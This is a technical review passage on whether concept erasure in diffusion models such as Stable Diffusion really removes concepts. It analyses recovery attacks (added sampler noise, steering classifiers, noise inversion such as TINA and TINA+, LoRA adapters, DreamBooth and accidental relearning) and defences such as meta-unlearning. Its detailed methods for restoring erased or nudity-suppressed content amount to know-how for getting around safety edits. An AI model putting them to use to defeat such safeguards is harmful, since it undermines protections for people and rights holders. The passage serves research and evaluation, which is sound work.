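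The two columns are hard to compare closely because one scores a crop and the other a whole picture, and individual scores vary by several points around each average, so differences of less than a point mean little. Gradient ascent also has an unusually high score on ordinary prompts, which leaves less room for an increase. And CLIP might score a patch of plain stone wall higher because it fits a church, even though any model could have drawn it by continuing what surrounds it. Still, the treated models all score below the untreated one inside the square, which the classifier's results had largely hidden.

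### Adding noise or steering

The noise test needs neither a picture nor any optimization. In one common family of samplers, each step combines the denoiser's current estimate of the finished latent, $\hat z_0$, with some of the predicted noise and some fresh noise $\epsilon$:

$$z_{t-1}=\sqrt{a_{t-1}}\;\hat z_0+\sqrt{1-a_{t-1}-s_t^2}\;\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)+s_t\,\epsilon$$

$a_t$ is the share of signal in the latent, and it grows as generation proceeds. With $s_t=0$, the starting noise and the prompt fully determine the result. A larger $s_t$ makes generation more random, and Lu and colleagues raised it beyond the usual range so that the latent would reach regions it doesn't normally reach. In some cases, this made the model generate churches again when both textual inversion and the prompt attack had failed.

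Part of the effect appears at ordinary noise levels. With a standard sampler that adds a moderate amount of fresh noise, the erased concept appeared in 13.0% of pictures for ESD-u, 16.9% for UCE and 20.4% for ESD-x. It almost never appeared with the deterministic sampler. Many users switch samplers for speed or looks, so an evaluation with a single sampler can badly understate how often an erased concept comes back.

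The figures for extra noise in the table on completion are harder to interpret. Lu and colleagues generated 24 candidates for each prompt at different noise settings and used CLIP to select the one most similar to the concept. If a model draws a church in 1% of independent attempts, the chance of at least one church in 24 attempts is $1-0.99^{24}$, or about 21%. The increase from ESD-u's 1.0% on ordinary prompts to 27.7% in this test may therefore come partly from selecting the best of 24 images. For UCE, the same calculation predicts more than the actual 21.9%, so the attempts aren't independent and the calculation only shows how much selection can matter.

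Lu and colleagues also sketch a proof that added noise gives the erased concept a probability above zero. The proof assumes that some trace of the concept remains, which is the point in dispute. Its conclusion is also very weak. Random noise can push the latent almost anywhere, so even a model never trained on images of churches would have some tiny chance of producing one. The measured rates are much better evidence than the proof, especially the contrast between 30.7% for ESD-x and 1.1% for STEREO under the same procedure.

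In another test, a small classifier learns to recognize the concept in noisy latents, and its gradient pushes the latent toward the concept at every step. According to a published summary of Lu and colleagues' results, the rates were 47.8% for ESD-x, 45.6% for UCE, 33.3% for RECE, 30.2% for task vectors, 5.8% for STEREO and 3.7% for gradient ascent. Adding noise as well raised the rate to 75.6% for UCE, about the same as its rate for unrelated concepts, and to 20.3% for STEREO, but only to 4.1% for gradient ascent.

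The task vector model's 30.2% is notable because learned embeddings had rarely recovered the concept from that model. But the steering classifier learned from pictures what the concept looks like, and it supplies some of this information at every step. The steering can't be the whole explanation, because the gradient ascent model resisted it, although that model may have been trained against exactly this kind of picture.

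The ranking of methods therefore depends on the test. RECE does better than ESD-u with added noise but slightly worse on completion. STEREO has the lowest rate of all with added noise but a higher rate than task vectors after ten borrowed steps. Lu and colleagues conclude that most existing methods rely on avoidance, which fits the results for UCE, ESD-x, ESD-u and RECE. They also say the dichotomy isn't absolute, and STEREO and task vectors fit it least well.

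### The cost to other concepts

Lu and colleagues measured side effects by having each treated model draw the 12 concepts it was supposed to keep. The three most resistant methods, task vectors, STEREO and gradient ascent, did the most damage. When used to erase Van Gogh's style, STEREO and gradient ascent also visibly altered pictures of churches and pictures in the style of Picasso.

One reason may be that concepts share features. A denoiser presumably uses much of the same machinery for Van Gogh's brushwork and for other thick, swirling paint, so lowering the likelihood of one distorts the other. Lu and colleagues similarly suggest that aggressive changes to what the model finds likely spill over onto neighboring concepts. They also ask whether erasing Van Gogh should affect related painters such as Edvard Munch, and vice versa. Without an answer, it is unclear how much of the change to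 neighboring styles counts as damage. But churches aren't a neighboring style, so at least some of the loss is unwanted.

The loss also doesn't prove that thorough erasure must do this much damage. Results with gradient ascent depend heavily on when training stops, and Lu and colleagues used far fewer training steps for springer spaniels and garbage trucks than for the other concepts, to protect the model's general ability. Damage to unrelated concepts is also a poor sign that the target is gone. STEREO and gradient ascent do almost equal damage, yet after ten borrowed steps STEREO reproduces the concept more than six times as often as gradient ascent does.

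### The same tests on an edited text encoder

Lee and colleagues ran the completion and noise tests on HiRM, which changes only the first block of the text encoder. After five steps by the original model, HiRM reproduced the concept in 9.4% of pictures. With added noise the figure was 7.0%, and the model drew unrelated concepts correctly in 81.1% of pictures, better than all seven methods above. Lee and colleagues copied the figures for those methods from the earlier study, so small differences may come from how each group ran the tests. The gap between 9.4% and UCE's 42.7% is probably too large to explain this way.

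HiRM leaves the denoiser unchanged, yet it beats UCE, RECE and both versions of ESD on a test meant to show whether the denoiser still has the concept.

This is probably because the original model runs only 5 of the 50 steps, which leaves 45 for the prompt to change the image. During those 45 steps, HiRM's encoder gives the denoiser conditioning vectors for something else, and classifier-free guidance amplifies their effect each time. Lee and colleagues' replacement concepts for objects include "Elephant". A denoiser that starts from a faint parachute and is strongly steered toward an elephant at every step will probably draw an elephant, even if it could have finished the parachute. UCE also redirects the prompt, but Lu and colleagues redirected it to an empty concept, which probably interferes less with the sketch already in the latent.

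HiRM's denoiser certainly still has the concept, yet HiRM scores only 9.4% and 7.0%. A model with a fully intact denoiser can therefore score low on either test, and STEREO's 3.2% after five steps is not far below HiRM's score. High scores are more informative, though it is unclear how much the borrowed steps contributed to them. Lee and colleagues present their figures as evidence of robustness, which is reasonable for a system where every request includes a prompt that passes through the edited encoder.

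Leaving the prompt empty during the remaining steps would separate the two explanations. HiRM doesn't change the denoiser's weights, so if its retrained encoder still treats an empty prompt much as before, HiRM should finish the parachute about as often as the untreated model does without a prompt. The outcome is harder to predict for STEREO and gradient ascent, because they do change the denoiser. Xiang and colleagues' attack, which also leaves the prompt empty, often recovered Van Gogh's style from STEREO, so STEREO's low scores with a prompt were misleading for at least that concept.

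## Starting from chosen noise

The random latent from which generation begins is also an input. Hosted services usually let users choose at most a seed, the number the software uses to generate the noise, but someone who has the weights can start from any latent. The starting noise goes straight to the denoiser, so edits to the text encoder don't affect it. If the prompt is also empty, edits to how the denoiser processes a concept's name have little effect. Several groups have used chosen noise to look for concepts that remain after erasure. They report very high recovery rates, but a later experiment on a network that had learned nothing changes how those rates should be interpreted.

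### Tracing a picture back to its noise

Inversion uses the deterministic sampler, which adds no fresh noise. Setting $s_t=0$ in the sampling formula from the added-noise test and solving for $z_t$ gives the step in the other direction, from a cleaner latent to a noisier one:

$$z_t=\sqrt{\frac{a_t}{a_{t-1}}}\;z_{t-1}+\left(\sqrt{1-a_t}-\sqrt{\frac{a_t(1-a_{t-1})}{a_{t-1}}}\right)\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)$$

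Repeating this step from the latent of a finished picture leads back to the noise that would regenerate the picture. But $z_t$ appears on both sides of the equation, because the denoiser's prediction depends on the latent being computed. Ordinary inversion uses the prediction at the previous latent instead, which is nearly right for small steps, but the errors add up.

Photo editors use inversion to find a starting noise for an existing picture. To test erasure, researchers trace a picture of a church back through the treated denoiser and then generate from the resulting noise. If the church returns, it seems that the denoiser can still draw one.

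### How likely the noise is

A model might produce almost anything if its starting noise is strange enough, so Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024) set a stricter test in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*. They argue that if a model has lost a concept, no likely starting noise should produce a good picture of it. They tested nine erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with six concepts, including churches, parachutes, tench and Van Gogh's style.

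The likelihood follows from the way the sampler draws its noise. Each of the latent's $k=16{,}384$ numbers comes independently from a standard normal distribution, so

$$-\log p(z)=\frac{k}{2}\log 2\pi+\frac12\lVert z\rVert^2.$$

This depends only on the length of $z$. Random noise scores about 23,300, and lower scores mean a higher likelihood, so the most likely latent is all zeros. But that latent produces poor pictures because almost nothing like it appeared in the denoiser's training. Rusanovsky and colleagues therefore measure how far scores are from those of random noise. They divide the distance for pictures of the erased concept by the distance for unrelated photos. A ratio near 1 means the concept's pictures are about as likely as the unrelated photos, and successful erasure should make the ratio much larger.

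The highest ratio for any method was just under 2.5, for ESD with parachutes, compared with about 2.2 for the untreated model. Picture quality barely changed either. When the erased concept was the tench, each of the seven treated models averaged 31.41 decibels on a standard measure of how closely its reproductions matched the original pictures, the same as the untreated model. A classifier recognized the fish in 76% to 78% of the treated models' pictures and 78% of the untreated model's.

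Rusanovsky and colleagues conclude that the treated models still retain knowledge of the concepts. The near-identical scores fit that conclusion, but they would also appear if the test's result didn't depend on a model's knowledge.

Rusanovsky and colleagues also looked for several starting noises that lead to the same picture. For five pictures of each concept, they found at least ten. These typically pointed in quite different directions, with an average cosine distance mostly between 0.6 and 0.8, where 0 means the same direction and independent random noises would score about 1. They suggest that fully erasing a concept "may be intractable" because so many starting noises can produce it.

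This is a good reason not to try blocking starting noises one by one, but it is weaker evidence about memory because much of the variety comes from the autoencoder. The search first finds different latents that the image decoder turns into nearly the same picture, then traces each back to its own noise. The untreated model gave almost the same distances as the treated ones.

### Inversion with an empty prompt

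Weng and colleagues included inverted latents in M-ErasureBench, using the same ten categories as for learned embeddings. They traced each picture back through either the treated model or the original one, then always generated with the treated model. These are the reproduction rates:

| Model used for tracing | Prompt | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | Empty | 92.9% | 94.9% | 94.4% |
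| Treated | Names the concept | 57.5% | 91.2% | 59.7% |
| Original | Empty | 57.3% | 95.2% | 79.0% |
| Original | Names the concept | 39.5% | 34.7% | 28.0% |

In the white-box setting (first row), all three rates are close to the 96.1% that the untreated model reaches with ordinary prompts. Even Receler, which blocked most other attacks, does no better than UCE.

With an empty prompt, UCE's rate is the same whether the original or the treated model traces the picture. This is expected, because UCE changes only the keys and values for certain words, and without those words the treated denoiser behaves almost exactly like the original. ESD and Receler apparently also change what the denoiser does with an empty prompt, so noise from the original model works less well against them. But this change doesn't protect them when the attacker traces the picture through the treated model.

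### A network that knows nothing

TINA, the first version of Xiang and colleagues' attack, improves on ordinary inversion by adjusting each latent until it satisfies the exact equation. It uses an empty prompt because inversion works less well on an edited model when the prompt names the erased concept. On an ESD model with the tench erased, ordinary inversion with a text prompt recovered the fish in 30% of cases, and TINA recovered it in 70%. In their paper on TINA, Xiang and colleagues called a successful reconstruction "definitive proof" that the visual knowledge persists.

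Their follow-up paper from August 2026, which introduces TINA+, undermines this claim. Xiang and colleagues replaced the denoiser with a network of the same design whose weights were random numbers. This network had never been trained on any picture, so every recovery from it is a false positive:

| Inversion method | Van Gogh's style | A celebrity's face |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inversion | 48% | 86% |
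| TINA | 60% | 88% |
| TINA+ | 0% | 0% |

TINA's more accurate inversion produced more false positives than ordinary inversion did. It produced Van Gogh's style from STEREO in 44% of cases, but from a network with no knowledge of Van Gogh in 60%. So the 44% result can't show that STEREO kept the style.

The earlier studies have the same problem. Neither Rusanovsky and colleagues nor Weng and colleagues ran their inversion on an untrained network, so we don't know how much the denoiser contributes to their high rates. They used different inversion procedures and pictures, so we can't simply subtract 48% or 86% from their results.

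### How the noise carries the picture

A simple case shows how an ignorant network can return a picture. Suppose the denoiser always predicts zero noise. The second term of the inversion formula then disappears, and each step only shrinks the latent a little. At the end,

$$z_T=\sqrt{a_T}\;z_0.$$

If $a_T$ is 0.005, the "noise" is a copy of the picture's latent at about 7% of its original strength. Running the sampler forward scales the copy back up and returns the picture exactly. The starting latent contains the whole picture, and the network contributes nothing. A network with random weights predicts something more complicated than zero, but the picture can be recovered in much the same way.

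More generally, if a network's output changes smoothly and the steps are small enough, every step can be reversed exactly. Every picture then has a starting latent that produces it, even if it shows something absent from the network's training data. The existence of such a latent is therefore not evidence that the network knows what the picture shows, and Rusanovsky and colleagues were right to ask whether the latent resembles real noise. But their measure uses only the latent's length.

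In trained models, too, inverted latents differ from real noise. *There and Back Again* (2024) finds that they contain visible patterns from the original image and that their neighboring values are much more strongly correlated than those in real noise. Weng and colleagues acknowledge that an inverted latent "inherently preserves concept-related information". In one test, they inverted images with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and generated from the resulting latents with treated versions of 1.4. The concept returned in 89.9% of cases for ESD, 78.1% for UCE and 90.5% for Receler, so the latent doesn't have to come from the model that uses it.

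Their proposed defense also fits this explanation. Partway through generation, the defense finds the area of the latent associated with the concept and replaces it with fresh noise. In the white-box test with an empty prompt, this lowered the rates to 35.1% for ESD, 54.4% for UCE and 42.2% for Receler. The defense runs during sampling, so anyone who has the weights can leave it out.

Rusanovsky and colleagues found another sign that inversion can carry a picture through a model. They cut a picture of a church into small patches and shuffled them, then inverted and regenerated the shuffled picture with a model whose concept of churches had been erased. After they put the patches back in order, the picture's CLIP similarity to the word "church" was only 10% lower than the original's, although a classifier no longer recognized a church. The model is very unlikely to have learned what shuffled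 churches look like, so the starting latent probably carried much of the layout.

They admit that inversion may seem "too powerful" for the purpose, but point out that the shuffled picture was reconstructed much less accurately and from less likely noise. This suggests that a trained denoiser contributes something to normal pictures, but that could be a general knowledge of edges and surfaces, with nothing specific to churches.

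### Checking the latent's energy

TINA+ looks for a symptom visible in the zero-noise example, where the starting latent was far too faint. In training, the denoiser sees latents of the form $z_t=\sqrt{a_t}\,z_0+\sqrt{1-a_t}\,\epsilon$. Xiang and colleagues call the squared length of a latent its energy. The product of the picture and the random noise averages to zero, and the noise alone has an average energy of $D$, the number of values in the latent. The expected energy is therefore

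$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert z_t\rVert^2\big]=a_t\lVert z_0\rVert^2+(1-a_t)D.$$

Near the noisy end, $a_t$ is close to zero and the expected energy is close to $D$. In the zero-noise example, the actual energy is $0.005\,\lVert z_0\rVert^2$, less than 1% of the expected value. For a latent the size of Stable Diffusion's, that is about 90 standard deviations too low.

The energy in the random network collapsed in a similar way. TINA+ therefore adds a penalty whenever a latent's energy falls far below the expected value. It also starts tracing from a slightly noisy version of the picture, because the earliest steps are unstable. Without the penalty, the noisy start still gave false positive rates of 28% for Van Gogh's style and 60% for the face. Adding the penalty reduced both to zero.

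Recovery from trained models changed much less. For Van Gogh's style, the success rate fell from 70% with TINA to 60% with TINA+ against ESD, and rose from 44% to 46% against STEREO. Xiang and colleagues also found that the energy in untreated Stable Diffusion stays close to its expected value, so the penalty rarely takes effect. This is good evidence that most recoveries from trained models don't rely on the trick that worked in the random network.

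### What TINA+ still recovers

Across eight erasure methods, TINA+ recovered churches in 78% to 94% of cases. The table gives the results for four of the methods, including STEREO, which had the lowest rate for churches:

| Method | Church | Parachute | Garbage truck | Tench | Van Gogh's style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvUnlearn | 92% | 88% | 80% | 80% | 68% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 92% | 94% | 90% | 82% | 70% |
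| ESD | 90% | 84% | 74% | 64% | 60% |
| STEREO | 78% | 80% | 66% | 66% | 46% |

The attack also worked on PixArt, which uses a newer type of denoiser built on a transformer. After Xiang and colleagues used ESD to erase parachutes from the model, ordinary prompts produced none, but TINA+ recovered them from 42 of 50 pictures (84%).

The high recovery in the table's first row is expected from the test's setup. AdvUnlearn changes only the text encoder, so the denoiser in this test is Stable Diffusion 1.4's own. With an empty prompt, the edited encoder can affect the result only through the null condition. The same denoiser also generated the target pictures, which came from the untreated Stable Diffusion 1.4. High recovery would be expected for TEA and HiRM for the same reasons, so the result doesn't reveal a new weakness in AdvUnlearn's training.

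AdvUnlearn's row is more useful as a baseline for the others, because it shows roughly what TINA+ recovers from an intact denoiser. Compared with that baseline, Forget-Me-Not did not impede the attack. ESD lowered recovery by 2 to 16 points, depending on the concept, and STEREO lowered it by 8 to 22, with the largest drop for Van Gogh's style. Each figure comes from only about 50 pictures, so small gaps mean little, but STEREO is below AdvUnlearn for all five concepts. STEREO may have damaged the concepts themselves, or the lower recovery may partly reflect the damage it does to images in general.

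Prompt attacks recovered far less from STEREO than TINA+ did. The most successful one recovered parachutes in 6% of cases, compared with 80% for TINA+. For three celebrities, all five prompt attacks scored zero, while TINA+ recovered their faces in 46% to 94% of cases.

### Whether the energy check is enough

The energy check catches latents that are too faint, but energy is a single number for the whole latent, so it can be exactly right while the values still outline a church. *There and Back Again* found patterns and correlations that a check on total energy would miss. Xiang and colleagues call the check a weak criterion and don't claim that it makes a latent indistinguishable from noise.

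A tighter control would change an input's content but keep its size. *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (2026) uses this kind of control in a different kind of probe, which strengthens selected features inside the denoiser. It compares each result with the average effect of 16 random sets of features, scaled to the same overall strength. If the random sets worked equally well, the selected features would have nothing to do with the concept.

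The random network is also an easy case to rule out, since it can't draw anything. Xiang and colleagues ran this control for only two concepts, Van Gogh's style and one celebrity's face, and the results for churches and parachutes assume that the check works equally well there. A harder control would be a capable model trained on everything except churches. Such a model could draw stone walls, towers and sky, and might regenerate a church from its inverted latent with normal energy. Photo editors already invert personal pictures that the model has never seen. So the energy check rules out false positives in which the latent supplies nearly all of the image, but it may not rule out those in which a general skill at drawing supplies what the latent doesn't.

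Xiang and colleagues also examined the denoiser's internal responses. When they fed the recovered noises for four concepts into ESD models, these responses formed a separate cluster for each concept, although the noises themselves didn't. They take this as consistent with leftover representations of the concepts, but the models may just be responding to faint traces of four different kinds of picture. Running the same analysis on the random network would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

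TINA+ can at least fail on a trained model, as it did on VisualErase, although that method's training closely resembles the test.

TINA+ needs an existing picture of the concept and is meant to reproduce that picture, not draw a new one. Someone who only wants a picture of a church therefore gains little from it, although an editor could use the noise as a starting point for variations.

*Beyond Prompt Attacks* (2026) measures how much steering it takes to bring a concept back, rather than giving a yes-or-no result. It steers the noise during generation and looks for the smallest intervention that makes the concept reappear, without tracing a particular picture. The amount of steering is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the steered and unsteered generation processes, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. This counts any departure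 from normal generation, including patterns that leave the total energy unchanged. A concept that the model still draws readily should need much less steering than one that erasure has made very unlikely.

By this measure, methods that only adjust the guidance during sampling left almost no barrier, and the concept had a leakage rate of 85.5%. Weight edits that removed the concept from the denoiser's own predictions raised high barriers and leaked little. Erasure can therefore make a concept much harder to reach through noise. The high recovery rates from ordinary inversion had mostly hidden this difference.

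## Fine-tuning and weight adapters

The tests with chosen noise change only the input to a treated model. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can also change the model itself, by training it further or by adding weights that somebody else trained. No erasure method can prevent this, so interpreting the results depends on how much the new training contributes. Pictures of Van Gogh's paintings teach a model about Van Gogh even if it had retained nothing about him, which pictures of unrelated things can't do.

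### How an adapter changes a layer

A layer of the denoiser multiplies its input by a matrix $W$. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps $W$ fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices,

$$W_{\text{new}}=W+BA,$$

where $B$ has $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $r$, the rank, is small. If $W$ is 768 by 768 and $r$ is 4, the adapter has 6,144 weights for that layer, about 1% of the 589,824 in $W$. Training adjusts only $A$ and $B$. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) notes that this also helps the model keep its other abilities.

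Anyone who has the model's files can add an adapter, so only the operator of a hosted service can refuse one. The user can also add $BA$ to $W$ permanently, and the model then runs as fast as it did before the adapter was added.

An adapter can undo an erasure edit exactly if the edit is simple enough. In the small example of UCE, the edit changed only the column for "parachute", and an adapter of rank one changes it back:

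$$\begin{pmatrix}0&0&1\\1&1&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&1\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

In general, a UCE edit that remaps $n$ vectors changes each weight matrix by a matrix of rank at most $n$, so an adapter of rank $n$ can reverse it. But an adapter of the same size could also teach the model something new, and counting parachutes in the generated images would not distinguish the two cases.

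### Adapters made elsewhere

Suppose someone trains an adapter on Van Gogh's paintings using an untreated model, and someone else adds it to a treated one. If erasure changed the layer's matrix by $\Delta$, the layer now computes

$$(W+\Delta+BA)\,x=Wx+\Delta x+BAx.$$

The adapter's contribution, $BAx$, doesn't contain the edit, $\Delta$. The edit can outweigh this contribution, or change the input $x$ by altering earlier layers, but it can't disable the adapter. If Van Gogh's style appears, much of it may have come from the adapter, which might work about as well on a model never trained on his paintings. The definition of removal excludes this case.

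An edited text encoder might still interfere with an adapter that responds to words in the prompt. Lee and colleagues found that HiRM's encoder also works in models customized with LoRA, so a block in the encoder can keep working after some changes to the denoiser. An adapter for the erased concept itself is harder to block because it can act in the self-attention layers, which don't take the conditioning vectors as input.

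### Training meant to restore the concept

Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, used ESD and UCE to erase ten objects and five artists' styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then tried to bring each one back with two kinds of brief training. One was DreamBooth, a personalization technique that ties a rare word to a few example pictures. The other reverses ESD. It trains the treated model toward the target

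$$\epsilon_{\text{target}}=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c^*)+\gamma\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)\big],$$

where $c$ is the erased concept, such as "church", $c^*$ is a broader one, such as "building", and $\gamma$ sets the strength. ESD subtracts what the concept's name adds to the prediction, and this target adds it back. For the one object they timed, the cassette player, either kind of training took less than seven minutes on a single consumer graphics card. The table gives the share of pictures in which a classifier recognized the object, averaged over all ten:

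| Erasure method | Before erasure | After erasure | After reversed ESD | After DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 74.9% | 0.5% | 76.7% | 47.0% |
| UCE | 74.9% | 11.2% | 48.8% | 58.3% |

Liu and Zhang conclude that both methods suppress concepts without eliminating them. Experiments with learned embeddings had already suggested this, and the DreamBooth results add less support than they seem to. After DreamBooth, the model treated with UCE produced recognizable chain saws in 98.5% of pictures, compared with 77.3% before erasure. Recovered knowledge alone can't explain a rate higher than the original, so at least some of the result came from the DreamBooth training. DreamBooth also cut the rate for golf balls, which UCE had hardly suppressed, from 68.5% to 15.0%, so it evidently does more than reverse the erasure.

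How to interpret the reversed ESD results depends on which model computes the training target. The formula uses $\theta$, while the paper writes the treated model's weights as $\theta'$, which suggests that the original model computes it. But the text elsewhere refers to signals within the erased models, which may mean the treated model does. If the original model computes the target, the training copies the church from a model that still has it, so a return to 76.7% is expected. If the treated model computes it, the result is much better evidence of leftover knowledge.

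The style results are even harder to use. The CLIP similarity between pictures and a description of Caravaggio's style rose from 0.226 before erasure to 0.971 after DreamBooth. A picture that matches its prompt usually scores around 0.3, so the 0.971 figure probably doesn't measure the same thing.

Liu and Zhang also propose that a concept doesn't count as removed if small changes to the weights and the prompt give it a probability above zero. This criterion is too strict, because brief training can also teach a model a concept it has never seen.

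### Why AdvUnlearn recovered slowly

Li and colleagues, who developed CeFlune, compared relearning across six erasure methods. They erased Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with each method, froze the resulting model and trained a new adapter in the denoiser's attention layers. The original model had generated 2,000 training images in Van Gogh's style, but a run of 100 steps with one image per step used at most 100 of them. They report the erasure rate, the share of images in which a classifier does not find the style.

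CeFlune's erasure rate fell from 99% to 6.5% after 50 steps and to 0% after 100, the same as an untreated model's. The rates for ESD, UCE, SPM and ConceptPrune ended between 1.5% and 18.5%. AdvUnlearn's rate started at 92% and was still 72.5% after 100 steps.

Slow relearning doesn't show that a model has lost a concept. Van Gogh's style took longest to relearn after AdvUnlearn, but AdvUnlearn edits the text encoder, so the denoiser never lost the style. Li and colleagues don't state which configuration they used for this test, but their count of changed weights for the parachute indicates that it was the text encoder. They list six linear modules with 7.09 million weights for AdvUnlearn, which is the size of one block of CLIP's text encoder.

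AdvUnlearn's slow return probably reflects where Li and colleagues put the adapter. With the other methods, a caption that mentions Van Gogh still produces the original conditioning vectors, so the adapter only has to repair the denoiser's response to them. With AdvUnlearn, the edited encoder turns the caption into vectors that mean something else to the denoiser. The adapter therefore has to train the denoiser to associate those vectors with Van Gogh's style, which it never did before. The 72.5% measures how hard it is to get around the edited encoder by retraining the denoiser, not whether the model's knowledge of the style was removed.

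CeFlune's drop to 0% also shows only that its protection doesn't survive 100 steps of training on pictures in Van Gogh's style. The model could have relearned the style from those pictures, so the result doesn't show how much of it was left in the weights. Li and colleagues see an advantage in the style's quick return, which would help a developer who no longer needs a concept erased.

### Return after unrelated training

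Training can also bring a concept back unintentionally, even when the training pictures don't show it. *Unstable Unlearning* (Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues, 2024) tested this with seven erasure methods, including ESD, UCE and MACE. Of the other four, SDD trains the model to treat the concept's name like an empty prompt, and EraseDiff has a similar aim but uses a more complex optimization. SalUn and SHS identify the weights that matter most for the concept and retrain those.

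In one test, researchers erased 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then trained the model on 250 pictures of ten other celebrities. In another, they erased automobiles, ships and birds and then trained on pictures of unrelated things such as trout, roses and lobsters. The table shows how often a detector found the erased concepts before and after this training.

| Method | Celebrities, before | Celebrities, after | Objects, before | Objects, after |
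|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4% | 95.0% | 19.2% | 99.0% |
| SDD | 55.6% | 96.5% | 0.0% | 35.5% |
| SalUn | 36.3% | 93.9% | 83.1% | 91.3% |
| SHS | 7.5% | 89.3% | 39.9% | 99.9% |
| EraseDiff | 0.0% | 69.3% | 0.2% | 99.5% |
| MACE | 4.2% | 39.1% | 4.5% | 3.3% |
| UCE | 0.1% | 0.4% | 2.3% | 3.0% |

Some of the starting rates are high, so SDD hadn't really erased the celebrities, and SalUn hadn't really erased the objects. The results for ESD and EraseDiff are much clearer. Pictures of ten people contain almost no information about the faces of a hundred others, so when those faces return, the knowledge must have been in the model. This is better evidence of stored knowledge than the deliberate tests provide, because the training pictures in those tests showed the concept.

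Even very little training can bring back erased concepts. In a smaller test with MACE and ten erased celebrities, the detector recognized them in 16% of pictures after training on only 50 images. With 250 images, the rate reached 12% after only 20 steps. In less than 1% of cases, an erased object appeared when the prompt hadn't asked for it, such as a car when the prompt was for an airplane.

UCE's results barely change in the table, although learned embeddings easily recover the concepts it blocks. Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest that UCE is robust because it edits the cross-attention layers directly. The small example shows how this could work, since training on the inputs for "sky" and the skydiving phrase changes only their own columns of the matrix and leaves the edited column for "parachute" as it is. Real conditioning vectors overlap, but one celebrity's name may overlap too little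 with the names of ten others to matter. UCE therefore keeps blocking a concept during unrelated training, even though the model still has the knowledge.

### What causes the return

Suriyakumar and colleagues explain the return with a simplified denoiser that consists of a single matrix. Let $C$ be the directions that belong to the erased concept and $S$ the directions in which the new training pushes the weights. $P_C$ and $P_S$ are the projections onto them, and $a_t$ is again the share of signal in the latent. Their main bound on the training gradient is

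$$\lVert P_C\nabla L_t\rVert\;\ge\;2\sqrt{1-a_t}\,\sqrt{\gamma},\qquad \gamma=\lambda_{\min}(P_SP_CP_S).$$

The idea is that if the two sets of directions overlap, new training also pushes on the erased concept. According to a second bound, even a small push can change the weights a lot in directions where the training pictures vary little. The paper therefore concludes that any overlap makes some return of the concept inevitable.

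The bound doesn't support so strong a conclusion. $\gamma$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix, and it is zero whenever $C$ or $S$ leaves out any direction. The bound then reduces to the fact that a length isn't negative. Even if $\gamma$ were computed over only the directions in $S$, it would be zero if any of them were unrelated to the concept. The analysis also assumes that erasure was complete, so whatever the simplified model learns afterwards comes from the new pictures. It therefore can't explain how training on pictures of ten people brought back a hundred other faces.

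A simpler explanation is that the new training undoes the edit. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024) found signs of this in *Safety Alignment Backfires*. They used ESD's method to train an adapter that suppressed nudity, then trained a second adapter on pictures of Pokémon. Nudity returned before the model had picked up the cartoon style. Subtracting the second adapter from the original model also made that model less likely to draw nudity, so the second adapter had apparently learned the reverse of the first, along with the style. The subtraction result rests on sample pictures, but the early return of nudity supports it. ESD's edit probably also distorts the denoiser's predictions for many ordinary pictures, so undoing it would be a quick way to reduce the training error.

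How the concept was erased also matters. When Kim and colleagues erased it with an adapter and then trained another adapter, the share of images flagged as unsafe rose from 3.9% to 20.0%. When they erased it by retraining the full weights and then trained an adapter, the share hardly changed (9.2% to 8.9%).

They also found that training FLUX.1 on Pokémon pictures raised the share of its pictures containing artists' signatures from 3% to 25%, although the training pictures had none. They regard the signatures as a suppressed concept. The developer hasn't published how it aligned the model, so it isn't certain that anyone suppressed them on purpose.

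Companies that let customers fine-tune a hosted model filter the training data for harmful content. Kim and colleagues point out that this doesn't stop harmless data from accidentally bringing a concept back. Suriyakumar and colleagues ask who is responsible when a user fine-tunes published weights and reintroduces a concept without meaning to.

### Defences against relearning

Kim and colleagues propose keeping the erasure in a separate adapter, called Modular LoRA. The user takes the adapter off before training and puts it back afterwards, so the training has no erasure to undo. They report that this preserves the suppression better than ordinary fine-tuning does. The method suits a company that controls the training, or a user who wants the concept to stay blocked, but anyone else can remove the adapter as easily as Receler's erasers.

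Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models*, try to make deliberate relearning harder. While erasing a concept, their method repeatedly simulates someone training the model on it, and adjusts the weights so that this training goes badly. Let $g$ be the gradient of the ordinary training loss $L$ on pictures of the concept, and $g_r$ the gradient on pictures of things to keep. For one simulated step of size $\tau$, the added objective is approximately

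$$L_{\text{meta}}\approx -L(\theta;\text{concept})+\tau\lVert g\rVert^2+\tau\zeta\,g^{\top}g_r,$$

where $\zeta$ sets the weight of the last term. Minimizing the middle term makes the gradient small, so relearning starts slowly. Minimizing the last makes the two gradients point in opposing directions, so that steps toward the concept damage related abilities. Gao and colleagues call this self-destruction.

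The relearning tests covered only nudity, on Stable Diffusion 1.4. When a model treated with a version of ESD was trained on pictures of nudity, nudity reappeared in 32.4% of images after 50 steps and 55.6% after 300. With meta-unlearning, the figures were 2.1% and 33.1%. Meta-unlearning also reduced the return of nudity for the other five methods tested, but never prevented it entirely. All runs stopped at 300 steps and used the same learning rate, so the results don't show how the defence would hold up against longer or more aggressive training.

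The self-destruction also seems to fade. After one step of training on the erased concept, the prompt "woman" produced a picture with no human features. The model recovered over the next 11 steps, though quality stayed low. For two painters' styles and two cartoon characters, Gao and colleagues show sample pictures in which the concept hasn't returned after 100 steps, but they don't measure how often it returns.

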